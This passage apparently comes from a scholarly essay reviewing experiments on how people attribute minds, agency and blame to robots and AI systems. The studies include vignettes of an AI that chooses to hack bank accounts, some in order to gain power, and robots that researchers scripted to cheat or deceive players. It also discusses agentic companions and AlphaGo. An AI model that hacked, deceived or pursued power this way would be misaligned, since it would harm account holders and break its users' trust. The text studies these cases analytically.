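The fifth study gives the clearest support for the effectance theory, because the machine's behaviour was the same for everyone. Waytz and colleagues showed 63 people six short videos of a robot called R1, each of which stopped before the robot had finished its action. In one video a person hits the robot, and participants read that it would either strike back or retract. Some participants only read the two possible endings. Others had to predict which would happen, with a dollar for each correct answer.

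Before seeing the endings, all participants rated how much of a mind R1 had on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.20 among those who had to make predictions and 1.65 among the others. If wanting to predict R1 made people see more of a mind in it, their ratings can't be measuring only something in R1.

The study's evidence is weaker than its design. Participants who made predictions said they cared only slightly more about predicting R1 than the others did, and the difference just missed statistical significance. They also tended to rate R1 higher on qualities unrelated to mind, such as efficiency, and the effect on ratings of mind was not reliably larger than the effect on these other ratings. So these participants may just have been more engaged, and therefore more generous to the robot in general.

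If people anthropomorphize things to predict them, doing so should make the things seem more predictable. In the sixth study, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot with a humanlike face, the real Clocky and some moving geometric shapes. Waytz and colleagues told each participant to think of two of these in human terms and to describe the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had anthropomorphized, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

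This fits Dennett's description of the intentional stance as a method of prediction, but Dennett claims that the method works, and the study measured only whether people felt that it did. Nobody had to predict what the puppy or the shapes would do next. The difference matters for the Clocky in the written description, which runs or jumps unpredictably. Deciding that it is in a playful mood may make its owner feel better but won't help her guess what it will do tomorrow, whereas deciding that her chess engine wants to win will help her predict what it does.

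Surprise could therefore be useful even if the trigger claim is true. It may prompt people to ask what a machine is trying to do, and they can then test their answer by using it to predict the machine's behaviour. Participants in these studies had little chance to do this, because they gave their ratings at the stage when people are only starting to wonder whether a machine has a goal.

### How much the ratings can show

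In all of these studies, people mostly denied that the machines had minds, even the unpredictable ones. Describing gadgets as unpredictable raised the average rating from about 12% to about 17% of the way up the scale, so people became only a little less sure that something like an alarm clock has no mind. Surprise may have a larger effect when people use real machines in everyday life, but we can't tell from these ratings.

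The questions also covered more than agency, since most of the ratings combined intentions with consciousness, free will and emotions. Someone could believe that Clocky pursues the goal of getting its owner out of bed and still give it the lowest score for all of these, because a machine may be able to pursue a goal without feeling anything. Apart from the museum visitors, the participants were mostly students or other people from a university, and no sample had more than 63 people.

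*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) later extended the theory, treating the wish to predict others and the wish for affiliation as two major reasons why people attribute minds to them. We seek affiliation with friends and monitor enemies to anticipate what they will do. If so, a person may think hard about what a dangerous machine is planning without feeling any sympathy for it.

Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, looked for a link between anthropomorphism and uncertainty outside the laboratory. In May 2020 they asked 289 adults in the UK to estimate figures such as how many people in the country would die of COVID-19 in the next week, and then to give the lowest and highest plausible numbers. People with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphize gave narrower ranges. Roberts and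 colleagues conclude that this tendency makes the pandemic seem less uncertain.

A simpler explanation is that these people also tended to expect a less severe pandemic. Someone who expects 1,000 deaths will usually give a narrower range than someone who expects 10,000, even if both are equally unsure in proportional terms. A correlation is also a weak test of the effectance theory, as Roberts and colleagues partly recognise. The theory implies that uncertainty makes people anthropomorphize more and that anthropomorphizing makes them feel less uncertain, so a correlation in either direction could fit it.

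In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a review of research on robots, Phillips and de Visser (2026) still list effectance among the three main causes of anthropomorphism. They suggest that people may anthropomorphise robots more when the robots are new to them, and less as they learn how the robots work. The temptation to imagine intelligence that Turing described would fade in the same way.

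Phillips and de Visser also describe a robot that moves away when someone approaches. One person may think it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. They say both interpretations can be valid, which is reasonable if they mean both are natural ways to experience the robot. But the interpretations lead to different predictions. A frightened robot should keep its distance, while a polite one should return to its work once the person has passed. If it does neither, it may only have been following a rule about nearby objects.

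### When somebody else intended the act

Other experiments keep the person who acts the same and vary the intentions of someone who influenced the act. These are closer to the story of Ernie, whom Diana created so that he would steal, though they mostly concern blame. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw published a series of them in *Manipulating Morality* (2015). Their participants read about someone who does wrong under pressure from a situation that a third party created. The third party intended the wrong act in some versions but not in others.

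Participants blamed the person less when the third party had intended the act, but only if the act closely matched what the third party had wanted. Phillips and Shaw traced this to participants' belief that the third party was controlling the person. Fischer thinks that the intentions of Ernie's parents make no difference to Ernie's responsibility. Many ordinary people evidently disagree, at least about cases like these, though this doesn't show that they are right.

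In seven experiments reported in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017), Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo found that people hold a manipulated person least responsible when the manipulator *bypasses* that person's mental states, so that the outcome no longer depends on what the person believes or wants. This dependence resembles List's condition of causal control. The finding also suggests why Ernie may seem more responsible than a man whose arm a neurophysiologist moves. Diana planned the theft, but it still depended on what Ernie wanted.

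Neither set of experiments separates foresight from intention. Someone who creates a situation in order to make another person steal normally also expects the theft, but people can expect a theft without wanting it, like a shopkeeper who leaves a door unlocked in a rough area. To find out whether foresight alone reduces blame, researchers would need to describe a third party who predicts the act but does not want it to happen.

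The results are also weak evidence about whether the manipulated person acts. Participants who blame someone less for stealing may still think that person stole. The findings about control and bypassing are more relevant to agency, because an outcome that would happen whatever the person wanted is hardly that person's action. But these findings support a requirement about where an act comes from, and the person could meet it even if the manipulator had foreseen everything.

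### An AI that robs banks

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five experiments by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado. Adults in the UK and the US read a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the theft of money from bank accounts. Participants then rated the user and the AI system from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome.

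In the first experiment, 50 people read that the user had only asked the AI to make money, and that the AI had chosen to hack the accounts. They rated the AI 80 as a cause and the user 42. When explaining their ratings, they mentioned intention or foresight in 26% of the responses, autonomy in 20%, and someone breaking a norm in 18%.

In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed in who chose the goal and the means:

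| Version | User as cause | AI as cause | User's foresight | AI's foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 81 | 52 |
| User chooses to make money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| AI chooses both, in order to gain power | 48 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

Participants rate the AI as more of a cause when the user's foresight falls by half, which seems to fit the common inference that an act belongs to the machine if nobody foresaw it. But the user who foresees the theft also intends and orders it, while the other users do neither, so any of these differences could explain the ratings.

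The ratings of the AI's own foresight suggest that people sometimes reason in the other direction. Participants attributed much less foresight to an AI that followed an order to hack a bank than to one that thought of the idea itself, even though the AI following the order should be able to foresee the loss at least as well. They may have decided first who was in charge, and then assumed that party knew what would happen.

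Participants also rated the AI as no more of a cause of the theft when it chose its own goal than when it chose only the means. Totschnig treats the ability to choose goals as central to self-government, as do Formosa and colleagues. Participants might agree with them and still give these ratings, because they were rating who caused the theft, and even the AI that chose only the means had thought of the theft and carried it out. The experiment therefore shows that people distinguish an AI that follows detailed orders from one that makes its own plan, but it doesn't show what they think autonomy is.

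In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI and tested 160 new participants. When the AI ordered the human to hack the accounts, participants rated the human at about 83 as a cause and the AI at about 57. Earlier participants had also seen the human as more of a cause in the original story, where the human gave the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order more easily than an AI can.

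When the AI asked only for money and the human decided to hack the accounts, the difference was even larger. Participants gave the human more than 90 and the AI less than 30, although a human user who made the same innocent request had received 51. People seem to think that a human who robs a bank came up with the idea with little help from the AI.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to a maker's foresight because it added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks effectively, but it released the system anyway to get ahead of competitors. A user then ordered the AI to hack accounts. In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user only asked the AI to make money. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, and their ratings of its causal role and blame did not differ significantly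 between the two.

This can be consistent with the view that the makers of Tom's robot would be far more to blame if they had known about the danger, because Porter's makers were careful, while the developer who skipped the tests was negligent. Participants may think that skipping tests is about as bad as running them and ignoring the result, and still excuse a developer who tested properly and found nothing.

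Adding the developer made the user seem less of a cause than in the second experiment, especially when the user had only asked for money, but it made little difference to how people rated the AI. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine contributes less when its maker knew what it could do. The evidence is indirect because the comparison is between separate experiments, and because the developer foresaw only that the system could attack banks, not that it would carry out this particular theft.

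A better test would keep the user's request, the AI's choice and the theft the same, and vary only whether the developer had predicted the theft. Carro and Lagnado told participants what the AI had decided and then asked about cause, blame and foresight, so they did not measure whether people thought of it as an agent. People can think that a thing caused something without thinking that it acted, as when they say that a storm caused a flood. The better test could ask whether the AI robbed the bank to achieve something, or whether the developer robbed it by means of the AI.

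Changing only the description of the machine can also change how people rate causes. In the last experiment, another 160 people read about an AI made of two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78, the model 69 and the user 25. When the story had described the AI as a single system, the user's rating for the same request was 51.

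## Experiments with robots that people watch or play against

If effectance theory is right, people should care more about predicting a machine, and see more of a mind in it, when they expect to meet it than when they only read about it. Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior*, varied whether people expected to meet a robot and how predictable its behaviour was. People who expected to meet an unpredictable robot saw it as more humanlike. They also accepted it more readily, so liking the robot may explain part of the effect. In the gadget study, by contrast, participants had found unpredictable gadgets less attractive.

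In other experiments, the robot does something unexpected while people watch or play against it. This lets researchers compare different kinds of surprise.

### Robots that cheat

In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues published *No Fair!!*, which describes an experiment in which people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. The robot was honest with one group of players. With a second group, it declared itself the winner of three rounds that it had lost or tied. With a third, it did this and also changed its hand to the winning gesture. Hart reports in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that players took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed gesture for cheating. They attributed more agency to the robot that changed its gesture.

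Both acts were unexpected, and both favoured the robot. But a robot could also announce the wrong winner because it mistook the player's paper for scissors. Misreading the player's hand can't explain the changed gesture, because the robot has to recognise the player's gesture to pick one that beats it.

In *HAI for Deceiving People*, Terada and Ito (2011) suggest why this matters. They think people usually take Dennett's design stance towards a robot. If it does something unexpected, people may have been wrong about its design, or it may have had an accident or broken down. If none of these explains the act, people look for an intention. Similarly, someone who pays for goods that never arrive may blame the delivery system or conclude that the seller is a fraud. So if people feel deceived by a robot, that is evidence that they have attributed an intention to it.

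On this theory, pursuing a goal efficiently is not enough to make a robot seem to have intentions, because people can explain its efficiency by its design. Terada and Ito also note that players in the rock-paper-scissors experiment attributed more mental states to the robot when it cheated in either way than when it played fair, so even an apparent malfunction may have had some effect.

In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, Terada and Ito (2011) had a robot try to deceive people in a Japanese children's game similar to grandmother's footsteps. The robot led players to believe that it was unintelligent and could not chant or move quickly, then unexpectedly changed its behaviour. Players got the impression that it had deceived them.

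In *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) varied who benefited from a robot's cheating by having it change its gesture to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie, or to turn a loss into a tie. A robot that cheats to lose is at least as surprising as one that cheats to win. But players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version. This is strong evidence that surprise alone does not explain why people see a cheating robot as an agent.

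It is less clear that the robot's interest explains the result, since turning a loss into a tie also helps the robot. Litoiu and colleagues suggest that people have an evolved "cheating detector" that protects them from exploitation. People may also be showing the tendency Morewedge found, which is to blame intentional agents for bad events. Both explanations depend on the player's loss, which in this game always comes with the robot's gain. Researchers could separate the loss from the gain by putting the robot and the player on the same team and letting the robot cheat somebody else.

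### Swearing, insults and a lost prize

Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, tested whether cheating matters because it breaks a social norm. We can explain why someone puts rubbish in a bin by pointing to the norm, but if they drop it in the street, we look for an explanation in their attitudes. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot. With each player, the robot did one of four things the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20: it changed its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player, or stretched its hand.

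Cheating, swearing and insults all produced stronger emotional reactions than stretching, but only cheating made players significantly more talkative. Players whom the robot cheated spoke 35% of all their words during those two rounds, compared with 15% for players it insulted, 10% for players it swore at and 7% for players who saw it stretch. The robot's behaviour accounted for about 17% of the variation in these percentages.

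After the game, players described the robot in writing, and coders who did not know how it had behaved judged whether each player saw it as an agent. Significantly more players described it as an agent after it cheated than after it stretched. Swearing and insults did not have a significantly greater effect than stretching, but they did not differ significantly from cheating either, so the experiment does not establish that cheating has a special effect on these descriptions. The robot also used exactly the same words each time it swore or insulted a player, which may have sounded mechanical, whereas its cheating depended on what the player had done.

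The coding may have exaggerated the effect of cheating. A player who wrote that the robot "rigged the game in his own favor" counted as attributing beliefs, intentions or desires to it. It is hard to describe cheating without such language, but easy to describe a robot stretching its hand without it. Waytz and colleagues' objection to counting words about agents in the marble experiment also applies here to some extent.

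Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, used ratings instead and added a human cheat for comparison. They showed online participants videos of Battleship, a game in which each player tries to hit ships hidden behind a screen. Each participant saw either a man or a robot play one game honestly and cheat in another, by moving a ship out of the line of fire and reporting a miss. The 179 participants included in the analysis gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

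| Player | Intentionality when honest | Intentionality when cheating | Intelligence when honest | Intelligence when cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 4.91 | 5.29 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Man | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.68 | 4.48 |

Cheating had a moderate overall effect on ratings of intentionality (partial η² = 0.12). But it raised the man's rating about twice as much as the robot's, even though people already assume that a man has intentions. Participants may have thought that moving the ship was more deliberate than an ordinary move, or they may have been reacting to the fact that it was wrong. Ullman and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people judge immoral acts to be more intentional than neutral ones. So the robot's higher rating doesn't show that cheating made it look more like an agent.

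The intelligence ratings rose for the robot and fell for the man. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people found cheating novel and clever in a robot but not in a man. The interaction between type of player and cheating was small (partial η² = 0.04).

People may blame a robot for a surprise even when the robot gains nothing from it. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes a scavenger hunt in which a humanoid robot called Robovie told students they had found fewer items than they really had, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students said it was at least somewhat morally accountable. Robovie had nothing obvious to gain, and it had only announced a wrong result, which rock-paper-scissors players took for a malfunction when their robot did it. A version in which the same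 mistake won students the prize would help show how much their reaction depended on losing money.

### Moving out of step

If unpredictability were enough to make a robot seem humanlike, unexpected movements should do so even when they achieve nothing. Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) tested this idea against an alternative in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*. Their *autonomy hypothesis* was that a robot seems more humanlike when it moves out of step with a person or starts movements itself, because it is then harder to predict. Their *feature-overlap hypothesis* was that moving in step makes a robot seem more like the person, so the person attributes more human qualities to it.

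The 53 participants in the analysis made head movements with a small robot that had a round head and no limbs. Half of them led the movements, and the robot led the others. Each person moved in step with the robot in one session and out of step in another, a week apart. They then answered two questionnaires about the robot's mind and chose how much of a sum of money to give it. They also did a reaction-time task designed to measure how far people take a partner into account.

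The results did not clearly support either hypothesis. These were the averages on the longer questionnaire, whose scores could range from 10 to 70:

| Who led | Moving in step | Moving out of step |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 26.3 | 28.6 |
| Robot | 28.0 | 28.2 |

The robot was easiest to predict when it copied the person, so the autonomy hypothesis implies that it should have seemed least humanlike in that condition. Its average score was lowest there on both questionnaires. But the differences in the table are about two points, with standard deviations of eight to ten points, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

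The longer questionnaire gave only weak evidence that moving in or out of step made no difference. The data were about 1.7 times as probable if it made no difference as if it did. The amount of money people gave the robot also followed no consistent pattern. People who led gave it 33% when it moved in step and 29% when it didn't, while people who followed gave it 24% and 32%.

The robot's movements were also random except when it copied the person, so participants had little reason to think it was trying to achieve anything. This may be why they reacted less than people do to cheating, though the experiments differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Some participants said they found it hard not to copy the robot, which may have affected their reaction times.

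### Repetition and response

On the longer questionnaire, people tended to see the robot as less humanlike in the second session, although the drop was statistically significant only for those who had first moved out of step. *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* (Abubshait and Wykowska, 2020) studied this kind of decline more directly. Participants sat opposite iCub, a humanoid robot, which repeatedly opened its eyes, looked at them and turned towards one of two screens. A letter then appeared on one of the screens, and participants pressed a key to identify it. iCub looked at the correct screen only half the time, so its gaze did not predict where the letter would appear.

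Before and after the task, participants answered a questionnaire that Serena Marchesi and colleagues had developed. They looked at pictures of iCub in everyday scenes and chose a point between a mechanical description and a mental one, such as that iCub is pretending to be a gardener. Scores run from 0 for fully mechanical to 10 for fully mental. The average rose by 0.57 points after 96 repetitions and by 0.58 after 176, but by only 0.08 after 256.

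Abubshait and Wykowska suggest that people lose the motivation to understand a robot that keeps doing the same thing, as effectance theory implies. But COVID-19 lockdowns left them with 26 participants to analyse instead of the planned 63. Individual changes had a standard deviation of more than one point, so the difference of about half a point could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, iCub seemed more intentional than before after the shorter sessions, and neither more nor less so after the longest one. Boredom could explain the lack of a rise after the longest session as well as predictability could.

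Marchesi and colleagues also used this questionnaire in three experiments in which 119 people watched short films beside iCub. In two of them, iCub greeted people, made eye contact and responded to the films with sounds and expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. Afterwards, people were more inclined to describe its behaviour in mental terms. In the third experiment, iCub only beeped and repeated the same movements while the films played, and people's descriptions did not change.

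A viewer might expect a robot to look sad during a sad scene, so unpredictability can hardly be the main reason it seems to have a mind. But the responsive iCub was also friendlier and looked at people, and either of these could explain the result. A useful comparison would be an equally friendly iCub whose expressions did not match the films. Its reactions would surprise people more but make less sense.

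### Who controls Robovie?

Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, came closest to separating the source of behaviour from its predictability. In one study, 80 adults watched the same four-minute video, in which the robot Robovie encourages a man called Matt as he designs a miniature Zen rock garden. Gary told half of them that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own while an experimenter in a hidden room watched the recording. She told the others that the hidden experimenter controlled all three.

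Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how capable Robovie was of things like remembering, thinking and working towards a goal. The average was 2.95 when they believed Robovie acted on its own and 1.38 when they believed a person controlled it. This difference is large for an experiment of this kind, at slightly more than one standard deviation (d = 1.08). Matt scored just over 5 with either description.

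Everybody watched the same video, so differences in Robovie's behaviour can't explain this result. Differences in predictability can't easily explain it either. A hidden person could make Robovie say almost anything, so the remote-controlled version should be at least as hard for a viewer to predict, yet it received much lower ratings.

A second study, with 303 people in the analysis, separately varied whether Robovie's speech, eye gaze and movement around the room were its own. Only speech significantly affected ratings of agency, which averaged about 2.4 when Robovie supposedly spoke for itself and 1.5 when an experimenter spoke through it. This suggests that people weren't simply counting how many behaviours came from the robot, since movement and gaze should then have mattered too. Speech may matter more because a robot needs to remember and plan to hold a conversation by itself.

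This suggests another way to interpret the first study. Gary's description of Robovie's behaviour as its own also implied that the robot was more capable. It scored 4.15 for remembering things when it acted alone and 2.07 when a person controlled it. Participants may have reasonably inferred that a machine that talks by itself must have a memory, whereas a puppet need not. If so, their ratings partly reflect what they thought Robovie could do, not just where its behaviour came from.

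Participants also gave both Robovie and its designer more credit for the garden's design ideas when they believed that Robovie acted on its own. On a scale from 0 to 6, the robot's average rose from 1.33 to 3.05 and the designer's from 2.75 to 3.98, while the hidden experimenter's fell from 4.05 to 0.88. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could have given Robovie more credit without giving its designer more. They evidently did not think that crediting a machine meant giving its maker less credit.

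Gary did not say whether the designer had foreseen what Robovie would say. "On its own" means only that Robovie had operational autonomy. Another group could read that Robovie speaks without an operator, but that its designer wrote every sentence and knows exactly when Robovie will say it. If people care only whether someone is controlling Robovie at the time, they should rate this version as highly as the autonomous one. If they think the designer is speaking through Robovie, they should rate this version more like the remote-controlled one.

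Two hidden experimenters actually controlled Robovie in the video, so the participants who gave it the higher ratings were wrong about this robot, though they were reasoning from what Gary had told them. The rock-paper-scissors robots had human operators too. Hart says one of his co-authors operated the robot in the 2010 experiment, and Yasuda and colleagues controlled theirs from outside the room. Players who sensed a purpose behind the cheating were right, but it was the researchers' purpose rather than the robot's.

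A surprising act that appears to serve a goal can therefore suggest that *someone* has that goal without showing that the machine does. This explains how the cheating studies fit with Gary's. People seem to decide whether an act has a purpose by considering what it would achieve, and whose act it is by considering what they know about who controls the machine. Nobody has tested this directly by telling some players that the robot cheats by itself and others that a person makes it cheat.

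Surprise alone explains the results less well. Cheating to lose did not have the same effect as cheating to win, and random head movements had no clear effect. In *A Reconsideration of "Intentional Stance"*, Terada and Ito (2010) asked people about the behaviour of sixty entities and found a similar distinction. People's judgments varied along two separate dimensions, how chaotic the behaviour was and how intentional it was. If people simply treated chaotic behaviour as intentional, one dimension would have been enough.

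### What people mean when they rate a robot

A high rating for intentionality may mean something different from what researchers assume. Zerka (2023) found that people judged a robot's ambiguous accidents to be intentional at least as often as a human's, and suggests that they see robots as deliberate, programmed machines. Someone who thinks this way may call a robot's stumble intentional because the robot only does what its programmer meant it to do. This reasoning is close to Hartree's reason for denying that computers originate anything. It might also explain why the honest Battleship robot scored almost 5 out of 7 for intentionality.

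Ratings may also depend on how long people think. Effectance theory belongs to a view that people anthropomorphize first and correct themselves later. In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds to robots*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) describe evidence for the opposite order, including a study in which people who answered faster distinguished more sharply between humans and machines. In their own two experiments, people who felt more conflict or doubt about their answers attributed more of a mind to a robot they had watched on video. The correlation doesn't show that the conflict changed their views, but it suggests that some high ratings come from people who are unsure what to think.

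Reaction times avoid some of these problems because people don't have to interpret a question about minds. In the iCub task, people identified a letter faster when the robot had looked towards it. This advantage was about 8 milliseconds in the shortest session and 15 in the longest, although the longest session barely changed how much people described iCub in mental terms. The small sample makes both results uncertain. People can also follow a robot's gaze without believing that it intends anything, just as they can follow an arrow.

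The reaction-time task that Heijnen and colleagues used has a similar problem. It measures whether people respond more slowly when a signal appears on their partner's side of the screen. Earlier researchers found this effect even when the "partner" was a wooden hand or a Japanese waving cat, which few people think is an agent.

In interviews for Gary's last study, 48 adults discussed whether it would be unfair to deny Robovie credit for its work. They were more willing to say that Robovie could be in an unfair situation when they believed it acted on its own, but they also said it could not experience unfairness. The gadget study combined its ratings of mind, so it could not have shown this difference between being in an unfair situation and experiencing unfairness.

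Having people bet on a robot's behaviour in new circumstances would test more directly whether they believe it has a goal. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors robot has cheated several times, and the experimenter announces that from now on the losing gesture wins. A player who thinks the robot wants to win should bet that it will start changing its hand to the losing gesture. A player who thinks it has a fault, or follows a fixed rule about which gesture to show, should bet that it will carry on as before.

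## Reports from systems in use

People in the robot experiments met a machine for a session or two and knew only what the researchers told them about it. People who build their own AI companions use them for months and know something about how they work from setting them up.

### A companion that looked up a school

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone treats as a friend or partner. Most reply only when their users write. Some users now add a memory that lasts between conversations, timers that run the model when nobody has written to it, and tools such as a web browser or an email account. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied these "agentic" companions by reading the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewing ten people who had built or modified their own companions.

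The projects were four companions, four assistants, one system documented as both, and three components for use in other systems. Feng and colleagues read the code and instructions without running them, and found that companions and assistants work in much the same way: the code gives the model an occasion to act, and the model chooses what to do. In a companion called pulse, a timer wakes the model from time to time, and its instructions let it explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if the model rests, the program saves a note about the quiet period, which the model reads when it next wakes. During a similar period, an assistant called Sentient removes duplicates and contradictions from what it has stored about its user. Both systems have operational autonomy, but only pulse can later tell its user what it did.

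Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and one described hers as a friend and assistant. The relationships had lasted between three months and two years, and six had never programmed before they started. Each interview took about an hour and covered what the women had set up, how they understood it, and which moments had moved or surprised them.

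One woman, identified in the study as P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not going to a particular school, but hadn't asked her companion to do anything about it. A timer later woke the companion, and it searched the school's website. She took this as an attempt to find out what had drawn her to the school, and was very moved. The interviewer asked whether her feelings would change if she knew that a program or a preset rule had triggered the search. P10 said they would not. She explained that she had programmed the waking, but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

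Another woman, P1, had set up a mechanism that monitored things and reported them to her companion. She said she knew AI has no consciousness, but that her companion felt more like a being with a soul as it became able to express more. P2 thought an independent personality was the core of an AI partner, and accepted that the personality might be simulated.

### What the builders knew

Turing wrote in 1948 that people are less inclined to think a thing intelligent once they have found out the rules of its behaviour. These women wrote some of the rules themselves, but P10's case seems to fit Turing's remark. She knew only when her companion would wake and which tools it could use, and she could not have worked out from the timer that it would look up the school. Turing was describing people who can explain and predict what a thing does, and P10 could do neither for the part of the behaviour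 she credited to her companion. Feng and colleagues likewise conclude that people perceive autonomy where the configuration leaves a choice open.

The interviews refute the cruder claim that nobody could build the mechanism that starts a machine and still see the machine as an independent other. A test of Turing's own claim would have to go further. Researchers could show P10 everything the model read when it was activated, then rerun it with the same random numbers and let her watch it make the same search each time. If she still said that her companion had decided to look up the school, Turing would be wrong about her. Bryson's pilot study, in which a robot seemed less autonomous to people who could see how it worked, suggests that some people would change their minds.

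P10 may also have been partly right. She did not choose the search, and knowing about the timer gave her no reason to think she had. We would need to know what she had instructed the model to do when the timer started it. If she had told it to look into things that mattered to her, she supplied the aim but the model still chose the search, as a florist chooses the flowers for a customer who asks for "something nice". If not, the search might show a concern that nobody had asked for, or it might be little more than a random pick from the model's memory.

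Some of the surprises in the interviews did not make a companion seem more independent. P6 felt hurt when hers failed to remember things about her, but she put this down to engineering and said, "He himself isn't like that." When P2's companion stopped expressing itself in familiar ways, she suspected a change in the underlying model. She tried to repair the companion and eventually put it aside for a while, partly because it no longer resembled the personality she had known. These failures were probably as hard to foresee as the search for the school. But the search made sense as the act of someone who cared about P10, whereas the failures did not fit the companions P6 and P2 thought they knew.

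We can't tell from these interviews how often people still see a machine as an agent after they learn how it works. Feng and colleagues recruited people whose public posts described both a companion they had customised and a lasting relationship with it. Someone who set up a timer, saw what it did and lost interest would have had no such relationship to post about, so the researchers would not have recruited them, even if 99 builders out of 100 reacted that way.

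The interviews also cannot show why the women kept attributing agency to the machine. Epley and colleagues theorize that people who want company anthropomorphize more, and nearly all of these women were in a romantic relationship with the machine. P9 built a file in which her companion could record its wishes, but only after she had come to see it as her partner. That view led her to build the file, so it is not surprising that knowing about the file did not change her view.

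### Move 37

In March 2016, Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles at Go, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program made by Google's AI company DeepMind. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Hassabis (2026), one of DeepMind's founders, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

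Tapson (2016) reports in *Google's Go victory shows AI thinking can be unpredictable* that one commentator called a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol "not a human move". Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, as saying that no experienced human player would ever have chosen it. On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee says he had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine", but the move convinced him that it was creative.

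Google reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. AlphaGo had first learned from games between human experts, so it could estimate how likely a human was to make any given move. The figure therefore describes human players, not the chance that AlphaGo would make the move or how uncertain the program's makers were. Google DeepMind blurs this by saying that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which sounds as though AlphaGo itself was unlikely to play it.

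The estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37 is also less remarkable than it seems. A Go board has 361 points, and about 325 were still empty when AlphaGo played the move. If a human has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing each of 200 empty points in a typical position, the chance of choosing any of them is 2%, and we would expect it to happen twice in 100 moves. Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated probability and helped him win. Nobody took it as evidence that Lee was an agent, because nobody had doubted that he was. Move 37 impressed people because it worked, whereas most moves that experts almost never play are bad.

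In the usual chess example, people can't foresee the machine's moves but can foresee that it will win. DeepMind's engineers could be sure only that AlphaGo would try to win, which they had trained it to do. Google says that the final score of four games to one surprised the company as well as everyone else.

AlphaGo's engineers could not have found move 37 by reading the program, because its preferences came from hundreds of thousands of games it had played against itself. But once the position had arisen, they could have given it to a copy of the program. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, identifies two sources of chance. Training was partly random, so a second AlphaGo trained from scratch might have played differently. The finished program also sampled possible continuations at random while it searched for a move. Even so, Bailey reasons that the program must have valued move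 37 very highly to choose it despite its low estimate of the chance that a human would play it. If so, a copy would quite probably have chosen it too. The engineers could then have known the move shortly before Lee did, though Lee would still have faced the same move from the same program.

Tapson argued that we have no insight into the methods a program will find by playing against itself, and that it is farcical to think we can predict an AI's worst behaviour when we can't imagine its probable behaviour. But his main example is itself a prediction. He expected an AI that trades stocks to maximise returns to rediscover every method people know, including illegal price manipulation, and to find others nobody has thought of. He based this on the program's goal, without knowing anything about its design. A bank that had read his article could hardly call the manipulation unforeseeable, so the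 case is a poor example of a responsibility gap.

### Two proofs of one conjecture

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written, computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers are sums of the same products, except that the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. Mathematicians have long known how to compute the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent.

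Both systems aimed to prove Valiant's conjecture. The conjecture itself determined how a successful proof would end, but for 47 years nobody knew the steps that would lead there. According to *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI, and the two proofs differ in their approach and in some of their parts.

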